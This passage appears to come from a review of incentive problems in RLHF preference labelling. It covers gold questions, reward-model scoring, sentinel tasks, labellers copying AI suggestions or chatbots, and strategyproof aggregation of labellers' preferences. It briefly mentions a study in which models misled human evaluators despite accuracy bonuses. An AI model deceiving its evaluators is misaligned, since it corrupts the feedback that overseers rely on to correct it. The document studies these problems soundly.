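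The schemes also assume that labellers want the same thing. A beginner who prefers simpler explanations than most of her colleagues do will match them less often, and may earn more by imitating their taste. Liu and colleagues, in their work on contracts, give this as a reason methods that compare labellers don't carry over well from tasks such as image labelling, where there is usually one right answer.

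### Scoring labellers against the reward model

A reward model is a cheap alternative to colleagues and experts because it can score every label at once, but it was itself trained on labellers' preferences.

Suppose 70 of 100 labellers prefer response A to response B, and the reward model fitted to their labels scores A above B by 0.85. The company then starts paying labellers a bonus for choosing the response the model scores higher. In the next round, ten of the 30 dissenters say they prefer A. The vote becomes 80 to 20, and the next reward model raises the gap to 1.39. The model now predicts 80% of labels correctly instead of 70%, and labellers match it more often, although nobody's judgement has improved. The remaining dissenters also have more reason to switch, because they now look less reliable.

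The company could score each labeller with a model trained without her labels. This prevents her own labels from influencing her score, but it doesn't help if the whole workforce shares a mistake. If everybody overrates long answers, a model trained on the other labellers' judgements will too, and anyone who correctly marks down a long answer will get a lower score. Correcting a shared mistake takes information from another source, such as answers that experts have checked.

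Choosing gold questions by a reward model's certainty carries a milder form of this risk. A model that overrates length may be most certain about pairs in which one answer is much longer, and a labeller who correctly preferred the shorter answer would then fail the check. The human review that Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest could catch such questions, provided the reviewers judge each pair before they see the model's choice.

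### Screening the workforce

A company can also choose its labellers instead of trying to change how they behave. To screen candidates for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank model outputs. They also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts, and asked which groups' sensitivities the candidates felt able to recognise. They aimed for about 75% agreement on each of the first two measures and a writing score of six out of seven, but did not treat these as strict limits.

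The labellers they chose agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A comparison group the researchers hired from the same suppliers without a screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. James describes a simple correction for chance, Bennett's *S*, which for two options is twice the agreement rate minus one. It is 0.45 for the screened group and 0.55 for the unscreened one. The groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that screening did harm, but it gives no sign that screening made the labels more consistent.

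A test of agreement with researchers also can't distinguish a careless candidate from a careful one with different tastes. Both fail, so the model learns from people who already think like its developers. Screening candidates once, before the job starts, acts as a filter, but if the company keeps measuring agreement and gives more work to labellers who score well, it is in effect paying them to agree.

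Much less is public about how companies screened and checked labellers in 2025 and 2026. The two 2025 papers on contracts and gold questions describe expert checks as the usual method, and Liu and colleagues add that companies otherwise trust labellers to be honest. They quote one worker on the labelling platform Outlier, who complained on Reddit that other people "tried to cheat and scam the system". Lambert describes preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, which suggests that any current cut-offs are unlikely to become public.

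### Filtering unpaid users

Companies have even less control over users who choose between two answers in a chatbot. They can't easily give users gold questions or ask them to repeat a comparison, and users lose nothing by clicking at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify attentive users from their choices alone. The two answers come from two models, one of which is known to be better. If careful people prefer the better model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

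$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose the better model about 37 times in 50, and a user who clicks at random should choose it about 25 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses this to estimate each user's attentiveness. The company drops the least attentive users and trains on everyone else's labels without weighting them by attentiveness.

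Cai and Li tested it on 400 simulated users who each labelled 50 comparisons. A reward model supplied the attentive answers, and the rest were random. Cai and Li then trained a language model on the labels with direct preference optimisation and measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained version. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised this win rate by one to six percentage points in all four main tests. In one test it rose from 63% to 67%.

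The filter works only if the two models differ in quality. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without the filter, although removing users based on their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

The method has trouble telling inattention from real differences between users. A user who chooses the better model 60% of the time may be fully attentive but find the two models close, or may pay attention only a fifth of the time and choose the better model whenever she does. In their analysis and main tests, Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. When that assumption fails, they suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account. Without such a correction, a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive and lose her influence on the next model.

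### Time, waiting and stress

Companies seldom describe the working conditions in which their rules about pay and quality apply. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, produced with the advocacy group TechEquity, presents testimony from data workers in the United States, based on a survey of 160 people and 15 long interviews. The answers are self-reported and come from data workers in general, not only preference labellers. The union also campaigns for better conditions.

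Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds said they spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter said they waited more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. At the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting reduce effective pay to $13.60 an hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76. A worker who has waited that long has good reason to accept whatever task appears, even one she doesn't understand. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for.

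Many data workers also have an estimated time for each task. More than half of the respondents with such estimates felt they were often too short for accurate work. If they are right, the estimates make it harder to take the care that gold questions and reviews are supposed to encourage. The same survey lists unclear evaluation measures and loss of access to work among workers' complaints. A labeller who doesn't know how the company judges her can't easily respond to its checks by labelling better.

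Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labellers under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. They draw on research and press reports about people who work with disturbing material on precarious contracts, with high daily volumes and little psychological support. Most of this evidence concerns content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that little of it comes from preference comparisons.

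They argue that strain shared by many labellers would not average out. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the reassuring answer. An even vote then becomes 53 to 47, which adds 0.12 to the score gap. At β = 0.1, this raises the policy's probability of writing the reassuring answer from 50% to 77%. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to detect. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and their answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 48 independent labellers.

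These numbers are assumptions, and the paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose giving models 200 prompts, some about distress or loneliness and others neutral, and measuring how soon and how strongly the answers reassure the user. Their planned pilot would compare three versions of one open model from successive stages of training. It would test whether the measurements work, but couldn't show that labellers' strain caused any difference. Their most direct prediction is that labellers favour reassuring answers more as their exposure to disturbing material grows. Testing it would require records that only companies and suppliers hold.

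### Do bonuses and checks improve labels?

Pay has had mixed effects on quality in experiments on other kinds of online work. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses for quality improved work on some tasks and not others, and concluded that a bonus helps only if extra effort can produce better work.

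This condition may explain why a bonus for correct verdicts didn't stop models from misleading the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. The study had no group without the bonus, so we can't tell whether it helped. But a bonus couldn't have given the evaluators time to finish passages that were too long for the time limit.

Bonuses are therefore most promising where a labeller has enough time and knowledge to find the better answer but needs a reason to look for it. The Prolific test of gold questions fit that description, since the answers were short and the cases fairly clear, but it lacked the comparison needed to show an effect. A direct test would randomly assign labellers to work with or without a bonus, have both groups judge the same pairs of answers, and train a reward model on each set of labels. Experts who had seen neither set could then judge the policies trained with the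 two models. Measuring only agreement between labellers would not be enough, because paying for agreement can raise it to 100% while making the labels worthless.

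## Human labellers who work from AI suggestions

On many labelling jobs, an AI model now proposes a label and a person accepts or corrects it. The main labelling platforms support this for images, video and text. In preference labelling, the model can mark the answer it rates higher, or list an answer's faults for the labeller to check.

Suggestions save time, but they also give labellers a new shortcut. A labeller who accepts every suggestion without reading anything is as accurate as the model. If the model is usually right, she will pass most gold questions and earn most accuracy bonuses.

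### Why accepting the suggestion pays

Holding a sensible view of the model's abilities doesn't remove the temptation. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who can either accept a suggestion or work out the answer alone. If she wants to earn as much as possible for her effort, she accepts whenever

$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{H}} - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

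Here *P* with the subscript "AI" is the probability that the suggestion is right, and *P* with the subscript "H" is the probability that she would be right alone. A correct answer earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and λ is the effort of answering alone, expressed in money. Suppose a correct answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and answering alone takes a penny's worth of effort. A labeller who would be right 80% of the time alone should then accept any suggestion with at least a 63% chance of being right. If that chance is between 63% and 80%, her own answer would be more likely to be right, but not by enough to justify the effort.

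### Better AI makes checking more expensive

In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that as AI improves and its errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep people checking rises steeply. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li generalise the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

In their model, the AI's suggestion is wrong with probability *p*. The labeller chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs her *c*(*e*). If the suggestion is wrong, she notices and corrects it with probability *q*(*e*), and otherwise she submits it. Her answer is therefore correct with probability

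$$1 - p\,\big(1 - q(e)\big)$$

In a simple case, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, so a labeller who catches every error bears a cost of 50 cents per task, and one who catches half of them bears 12.5 cents. If the company pays *R* dollars for each correct answer, her average gain is

$$R\,\big(1 - p(1 - e)\big) - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

This is highest at *e* = *Rp*, so catching half the errors requires *R* = 0.5/*p*:

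| | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pay needed per correct answer | $2.50 | $50 |
| Accuracy if she accepts everything | 80% | 99% |
| Accuracy if she catches half the errors | 90% | 99.5% |
| Average pay per task | $2.25 | $49.75 |
| Pay per error corrected | $22.50 | $9,950 |

At the lower error rate, labellers earn nearly all of this money because the AI is accurate. A labeller who accepts every suggestion still earns $49.50 per task on average, only 25 cents less than one who catches half the errors.

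Yin and colleagues prove that this happens under every linear rule, meaning any rule that pays in proportion to correct answers. Write *W* for the payment on a task, which can't be negative, and assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller. To keep her effort above a chosen minimum, the average payment must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[W] \ge \frac{C}{p}$$

where *C* is a positive constant that depends on the minimum. Checking only a random sample of answers doesn't help, because payment is still proportional to accuracy.

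Their second theorem covers any rule based on accuracy alone, as long as more correct answers never reduce the pay. This includes bonuses for reaching a pass mark, ordinary gold questions and agreement pay. With μ(*w*) for what *w* dollars are worth to the labeller, and μ<sup>−1</sup> for its inverse, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[W] \ge \mu^{-1}\!\left(C \log \frac{1}{p}\right)$$

This also grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but much more slowly if the labeller is indifferent to risk. As *p* falls from 0.2 to 0.01, log(1/*p*) roughly triples, while 1/*p* rises twentyfold.

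The proof of the second theorem requires a single payment rule to keep effort up at every error rate. A company that knows *p* can pay less by designing a rule for that error rate. In the example with *p* at 0.01, it could pay $82 for a batch of 100 tasks if every answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The labeller would again do best by catching half the errors, and the average cost would be about 50 cents per task instead of $49.75. But the company would have to check all 100 answers, and the labeller would get nothing for 39% of her batches. If the AI's error rate then fell to 0.1%, the same bonus would lead her to catch only about 7% of errors, so the company would have to redesign the bonus each time the AI improved.

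Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers of Bastani and Cachon's work, describes three ways a rational company might respond. It could delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI that fails in predictable places. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the tasks, its error rate on those tasks is 10%. The company then needs to pay $5 per correct answer on them instead of $50, and need not check the rest.

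### Rewarding corrections of known errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is the sentinel task, a task on which the company knows that the AI's suggestion is wrong. Each task has a probability ρ of being a sentinel, and the labeller earns a bonus *b* for each sentinel she answers correctly. She chooses her effort before she knows which tasks are sentinels, and her best choice, *e*\*, satisfies

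$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e^*) = c'(e^*)$$

The left side is what slightly more effort adds to her expected bonus, and the right side is the burden of that extra effort. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the equation. In the simple case where each dollar is worth the same to her, the equation reduces to *e* = ρ*b*. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, a $10 bonus leads her to catch half the errors whether the AI is wrong 20% of the time or 0.01%. She earns the bonus on half the sentinels, so the bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per task. The company also pays to make the sentinels, which provide no new labels.

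The best bonus depends on the other costs. A smaller bonus leaves money for more labels, but they contain more errors. When a company wants to estimate an average from its labels and pays a fixed amount *w*<sub>0</sub> per task, the best bonus in the simple case is √*w*<sub>0</sub>/ρ, where ρ is the fraction of tasks that are sentinels. With a fixed payment of $0.25 and 5% sentinels, the best bonus is $10, and the company spends as much on bonuses as on fixed payments.

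A company can make sentinels by altering the AI's suggestions or by reusing old suggestions that people had to correct. Altered suggestions are easy to produce in large numbers but may not look like the AI's natural mistakes. If the answer is a number, a small change may leave it acceptable, and a large one may be obvious. Old mistakes look natural because the AI made them, but the company needs a stock of them. That stock includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, which may be easier to spot than the ones that get through.

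Like gold questions, sentinels stop working if labellers can recognise them at a glance. If a labeller only suspects which tasks are sentinels, the bonus still works, but less well. With a $10 bonus, she catches 50% of the errors if she thinks an ordinary task has a 5% chance of being a sentinel, but only 40% if she thinks the chance is 4%.

Yin and colleagues tested the method using real data and simulated labellers. In one experiment, they estimated how many people approved of the messages Joe Biden and Donald Trump gave after the 2020 election, using answers to a Pew Research Center survey as the true labels. In the other, they estimated a relationship between two properties of proteins. They compared sentinel bonuses with three methods that paid labellers enough to catch 80% of the AI's errors. For equally precise estimates, sentinel bonuses cost about 80% less on the survey and 70% less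 on the protein data.

It also gave more precise estimates than the other methods when labellers thought sentinels were 20% rarer than they really were, and when labellers responded to bonuses only 25% to 75% as strongly as the company expected. But the simulated labellers followed the theory's formulas, so the experiments show what a company could save if real labellers behave as the theory predicts.

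### Bonuses for answering independently

Holstein and colleagues tested a related bonus on 180 people recruited through Prolific. Each had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. They saw the AI's suggestion and a rough measure of its confidence, then either accepted the suggestion or gave their own answer on another screen that didn't show it.

One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. A second earned 3 pence plus a 3-pence bonus if they had answered independently. A third earned 3 pence plus a 6-pence bonus for a correct independent answer, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

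| | Pay for accuracy only | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus improved accuracy most where the AI was weak, although people completed fewer images. The bonus on every image slightly reduced accuracy. Some people chose to answer independently but then entered the AI's answer, and several wrote that they did this for the bonus. The rate of such matching answers was 45% with the bonus on every image and 17% with no bonus, though some of these people may have reached the same answer honestly.

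A sentinel bonus would not reward this trick, because it is paid only for finding an error, and copying the suggestion on a sentinel always gives a wrong answer. Holstein and colleagues' bonus rewarded people for choosing to answer independently.

### Chatbots the company doesn't know about

A labeller can also get suggestions from a chatbot without telling anyone. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 each in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that the task took four minutes, which made the pay $15 an hour. A worker who pasted the abstract into a chatbot and finished in one minute would have earned $60 an hour.

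Researchers trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones and applied it to 46 summaries by 44 workers. It classified 33% to 46% of them as written by a chatbot, depending on the confidence threshold. Keystroke records supported the estimate. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier classified all five as human. Most of the summaries it classified as written by a chatbot shared little text with the original abstract, so workers had probably pasted them from somewhere else. With so few summaries, the true rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 61%.

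A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used chatbots when they had no instructions about them. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making chatbots harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced this by about half. The chatbot summaries were good but similar to one another. Summaries from workers who were asked not to use chatbots contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A company that checked only quality might therefore reward the workers who ignored the request.

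These figures are three years old and come from writing tasks, so they don't show how many labellers use chatbots to compare answers. Chatbot use would be harder to detect in preference labels, because a single click leaves no text for a classifier to examine. Sentinels are also harder to make when the company doesn't control the assistant. The company would have to find tasks that the labeller's chatbot gets wrong, and Yin and colleagues warn that adding these can distort the mix of tasks.

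### When AI critiques help people find errors

A critique can make checking easier because it points to a possible mistake that a labeller can confirm or reject. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write such critiques of computer code. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python took about 50 minutes to review one answer, about 25 times as long as an earlier labeller might have spent comparing two summaries.

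OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one, so that the locations of the errors were known. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. Contractors then compared critiques of the altered code. They agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse in automated tests.

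CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also raised more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that didn't exist.

OpenAI contractors who started with a review prefilled with CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false or trivial complaints. They often deleted comments but added new ones less often, which suggests that the critique influenced which faults they looked for more than whether they accepted its comments.

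McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique available, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors rated "flawless" answers again without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates how much critiques help people notice errors, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and its arguments may have persuaded some reviewers.

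The researchers did not train a policy on labels made with CriticGPT's help because they considered it too expensive. They warn that a critic can introduce its own consistent biases, which could make the trained policy worse. Critiques also solve only part of the incentive problem. A labeller paid for accuracy has little reason to look for bugs the critic missed, and even less as the critic improves.

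### Preferences have no answer key

The incentive theory assumes that labellers are rational and self-interested, and that every task has a correct answer the company can check. The first assumption doesn't always hold, because a conscientious labeller may check carefully without a bonus, and a tired one may miss errors however large the bonus is.

The second assumption is a bigger obstacle for preference labels. If 55 of 100 people prefer answer B, an AI that suggests A hasn't made an error. Paying a bonus for choosing B would penalise the 45 people who prefer A. Sentinels therefore have to use pairs with a clear answer, but labellers may notice this and accept the suggestion whenever the choice is close. Holstein and colleagues also say their bonuses would be harder to use for subjective judgements of quality.

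When labellers accept AI suggestions on close comparisons, they can change what the policy learns. Suppose 45 of 100 labellers would prefer A, the AI suggests A to all of them, and half accept without reading. If the other half vote as they would have done alone, A's share of the labels, all recorded as human, rises from 45% to 72.5%. The reward model then learns the AI's preference for A, and at β = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to write either answer ends up writing A 99.99% of the time instead of 12%.

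The expert checks and repeated questions that Liu and colleagues studied would miss a labeller who accepts every AI suggestion. She will give the same answers to repeated questions if the AI repeats its suggestions, and she will often agree with an expert who has seen the same suggestions.

A company could check some preference labels by inserting errors. It could put a factual mistake into one of two otherwise similar answers, have the AI recommend that answer, and pay a bonus to labellers who choose the other. This would reward labellers for checking facts but not for judging tone or usefulness carefully. For tone and usefulness, the company could record the labeller's choice before showing the suggestion, although it would lose most of the time that suggestions save.

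## Labellers who have a stake in the finished model

Unlike a careless labeller, who wants to finish quickly, a labeller with a stake in the finished model wants it to behave in a particular way and may work hard to make that happen. She reads both answers and knows which one she prefers and how strongly, but she gives whichever label will move the policy furthest towards her own view. Paying her to take more care doesn't remove her reason to mislead, because her reward is the finished model itself.

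### Three labellers and one setting

Suppose a company asks three labellers how blunt its chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. They want 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and each wants the final setting to be as close as possible to her own figure. If the company averages their answers and all three answer honestly, the setting is 0.5. The third labeller can raise this to 0.53 by answering 1. If the scale had no upper limit, she could answer 2.1 and get exactly 0.9.

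The others can exaggerate too. If the first answers 0 and the third answers 1, the second can answer 0.2 and get the 0.4 she wants. None of them can then do better by changing her own answer, and the company has three dishonest answers.

If the company uses the median instead, honest answers give 0.4. The third labeller can answer 0.9 or 1 and the result is still 0.4. If she answers 0.3, the median falls to 0.3, which is worse for her. The other two can't gain by lying either. A rule is called strategyproof if no labeller can ever gain by reporting false preferences. However, the median doesn't reflect how far anyone is from the result, so it would be 0.4 whether the third labeller wanted 0.41 or 0.9.

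### Exaggerating with comparisons

A preference label records which of two answers a labeller chose, but not how strongly they preferred it. In the Bradley-Terry model, a stronger preference means more consistent choices, so a labeller can exaggerate a preference by choosing the same way every time. Suppose two labellers mildly prefer gentle answers and choose the blunt one 40% of the time, while a third prefers blunt answers and chooses them 70% of the time. The pooled vote is 50–50. If the third labeller chooses the blunt answer every time, it gets 60% of the vote. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to write either answer would then write the blunt one 98% of the time.

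A labeller can also lie about answers that aren't her favourite. In the earlier case, 60 labellers rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. B gets the highest score, an average win share of 70%, because every labeller prefers it to C. If 21 of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 59.5%, below A's 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing the answer that beats every other one head to head. Here that answer is A, so its supporters wouldn't need to lie.

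### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the problem for *k* labellers who each compare *n* pairs chosen in advance. Each labeller values an answer by adding up its features, such as clarity and warmth, with her own weights θ<sub>*i*</sub>. Her benefit from a policy, *J*<sub>*i*</sub>, is the average value of its answers to her. An honest labeller follows the Bradley-Terry rule with her true weights. A strategic one picks false weights and labels as somebody with those weights would. The training method is strategyproof if

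$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

for every labeller, every choice of false weights and every set of labels from the others. Here *D*<sub>*i*</sub>\* stands for her honest labels, *D̃*<sub>*i*</sub> for her false ones, *D*<sub>−*i*</sub> for everybody else's, and π̂ for the policy that training produces.

The definition concerns false preferences rather than individual false labels because honest labels are noisy. An honest labeller who prefers A may still pick B 30% of the time. If she could later change a B to an A, it would be unclear whether she was manipulating the model or correcting a mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by comparing the average results of honest and false preferences. Exaggerating a preference still counts as lying, because larger weights make a labeller's choices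 more consistent.

One of their examples has two labellers. The first cares only about one feature, which we can call clarity, and the second only about another, warmth. The method trains the policy to give the answer with the highest total value to both:

| | Clarity | Warmth | Total with honest reports | Total if the first labeller claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
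| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the labellers report honestly, the policy gives answer A, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If the first labeller falsely reports that she dislikes warmth as much as she likes clarity, the policy gives answer B, which is worth 0.75 to her and nothing to the second labeller.

This lie works against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method for labellers with diverse preferences. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help the worst-off labeller. In the worst case for Pessimistic Social Welfare, one liar can reduce the average benefit almost to zero by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about. That case is extreme because the other labellers' combined preferences are only as strong as the strongest claim one labeller can make.

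Preventing all such lies can reduce the average benefit just as much. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* labellers can end up with only 1/*k* of the best achievable average benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which implies that if a strategyproof voting rule can produce three or more outcomes, it must always follow the same voter. Choosing which labeller to follow at random doesn't help much. Suppose 40 labellers each have a different favourite answer, and all have the same second choice, which they like almost as much. The second choice would please everyone, but this rule would pick one labeller's favourite, which pleases only that labeller.

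### A median for reward models

To avoid this drawback, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that is only approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate set of weights to each labeller's data and surrounds each estimate with a range of plausible values. Taking the median weight for each feature across labellers then gives a range of possible medians, and the algorithm chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over that range.

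With high probability, the most that labeller *i* can gain by lying is proportional to

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out a logarithmic term. Here *d* is the number of features, and κ<sub>*i*</sub> is large when her comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that training could produce. Four times as many labels from each labeller halve the possible gain. Some gain remains because errors in the estimates can change which way a median points.

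If labellers are honest, the gap between the policy and the best one is at most roughly proportional to √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). Adding labellers (*k*) reduces the first term but increases the second. A company that doubles the number of labellers needs four times as many labels from each person (*n*) to keep the second term the same.

The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The features must be known, and each labeller's values must be a weighted sum of them. The policy must also be able to set every feature independently, so that labellers in effect vote on each one separately. The example of clarity and warmth breaks this assumption, because the clearer answer is less warm. Real answers often involve such conflicts. For example, a reply can't be both very short and complete. The method also relies on the median being close to the average when there are many labellers. This is reasonable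 if the population is symmetrical, but if a large minority feels strongly in one direction, the median and average stay different however many people take part.

### When pooled labels are already strategyproof

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary pooling can resist lying in one special case, where the model chooses between two options at the rates its scores predict (β = 1) and the questions it gets in use are distributed like those in training. People then benefit as much on average as if the model picked a random labeller for each question and made that person's choice. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that preferences are weighted sums of known features.

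If labellers' honest choices never vary, none of them can gain by lying, because a labeller's answer matters only when the draw picks her, and then the honest answer is best. This doesn't hold for the labeller who honestly chose blunt answers 70% of the time, because she could exaggerate her preference. It also doesn't hold for the lie about B and C, which helps A's supporters only because the policy can write A every time. If the policy often had to choose between B and C, the lie would more often give A's supporters their last choice.

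Following random labellers still does worse than the best policy, and the loss has no upper limit when a few people care a great deal and most people care slightly in the other direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues found smaller losses on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. That extreme pattern didn't arise in their data.

### Charging for influence

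Another approach is to charge people for their influence on the model. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model of its preferences. The provider trains the policy to maximise the groups' total value, less a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without charges, a group can nearly always gain by lying, and it can usually do so by understating how much it values the output it likes least.

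Their solution extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, a standard tool of auction theory. Each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others:

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{best policy without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{policy with } i)$$

where *W*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the total value to the other groups, less the same penalty. In the example of clarity and warmth, ignore the penalty and treat each labeller as a group. If the first labeller is honest, the policy gives answer A, just as it would if only the second labeller took part. She pays nothing and keeps a benefit of 0.5. If she lies and gets answer B, she gains 0.75 but pays the 0.5 that the second labeller has lost, which leaves her with 0.25. Honesty is now her best choice. The second labeller pays 0.25 even though she is honest, because without her the policy would have given answer B.

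Sun and colleagues tested the charges with Llama 2, a language model from Meta, using two simulated groups at a time. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group got a more favourable model by overstating its size or exaggerating how much its preferences differed from the other group's. But in every case, a group did best after the charges if it reported honestly.

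Calculating the exact charges requires an additional training run for each group. The researchers suggest approximations that need less computation, such as comparing the final policy with versions saved during training, but that comparison weakens the guarantee. Participants also pay the provider. This could suit customers who buy a shared model, but a company can hardly charge the contractors it has hired to label.

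### Weighting labellers by accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence itself as the payment. In each round, labellers report the probability that one answer is better than another. The company trains the policy on a weighted average of their reports and later observes which answer customers preferred. It then updates each labeller's weight:

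$$w_{t+1} = w_t\,\big(1 - \alpha\,(\text{report} - \text{outcome})^2\big)$$

where the outcome is 1 or 0, α sets the size of the change, and the squared error is averaged over all the questions in the round. A labeller who believes the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Exaggeration therefore costs her influence in later rounds.

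Over *T* rounds, the company's total error exceeds that of the best single labeller by an amount that grows as √*T*, so the excess per round shrinks towards zero, which doesn't happen with simple averaging. The median isn't strategyproof because each of these labellers wants the company to pick their own report, whatever the final setting. They all converge on one figure, which may not be any labeller's real opinion.

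Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real labellers care about the finished policy. Such a labeller could answer accurately for weeks to give her answers more weight, then use that weight on the question that matters to her. Hao and Duan also assume that each labeller treats her own preference as a forecast of what customers will prefer. A labeller who knows her taste is unusual would keep more influence by reporting the customers' taste instead of her own, much as a labeller paid for agreement does.

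The method makes more sense when there is a fact to discover. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, applies the idea to tasks such as predicting traffic, where workers may misreport to gain influence or payment.

### Who has a stake?

These papers show that labellers could benefit from misreporting, but not that they do it. Sun and colleagues represented their groups with reward models, Hao and Duan (2024) used simulated labellers, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treated people's recorded choices as honest. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, warn that a malicious labeller could give high ratings to unethical answers, but their example is hypothetical. The closest real example Hao and Duan cite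 is weather forecasters overstating the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence.

Hired contractors probably have the weakest motive on most tasks, since they may never use the model and depend on the work for money. They may care more about the answers to political questions. If a team of 40 is evenly split and one labeller goes from choosing answer A 70% of the time to always choosing it, A's share of the vote rises from 50% to 50.75%. At β = 0.1, that raises the policy's probability of writing A from 50% to 57%. The effect would be much smaller on a less evenly split question.

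Users care more about the result, but each user has very little influence on it unless many act together. People who take part in a public consultation on a model's behaviour have an even clearer stake, and an organised group could ask its members to take part and give the same answers.

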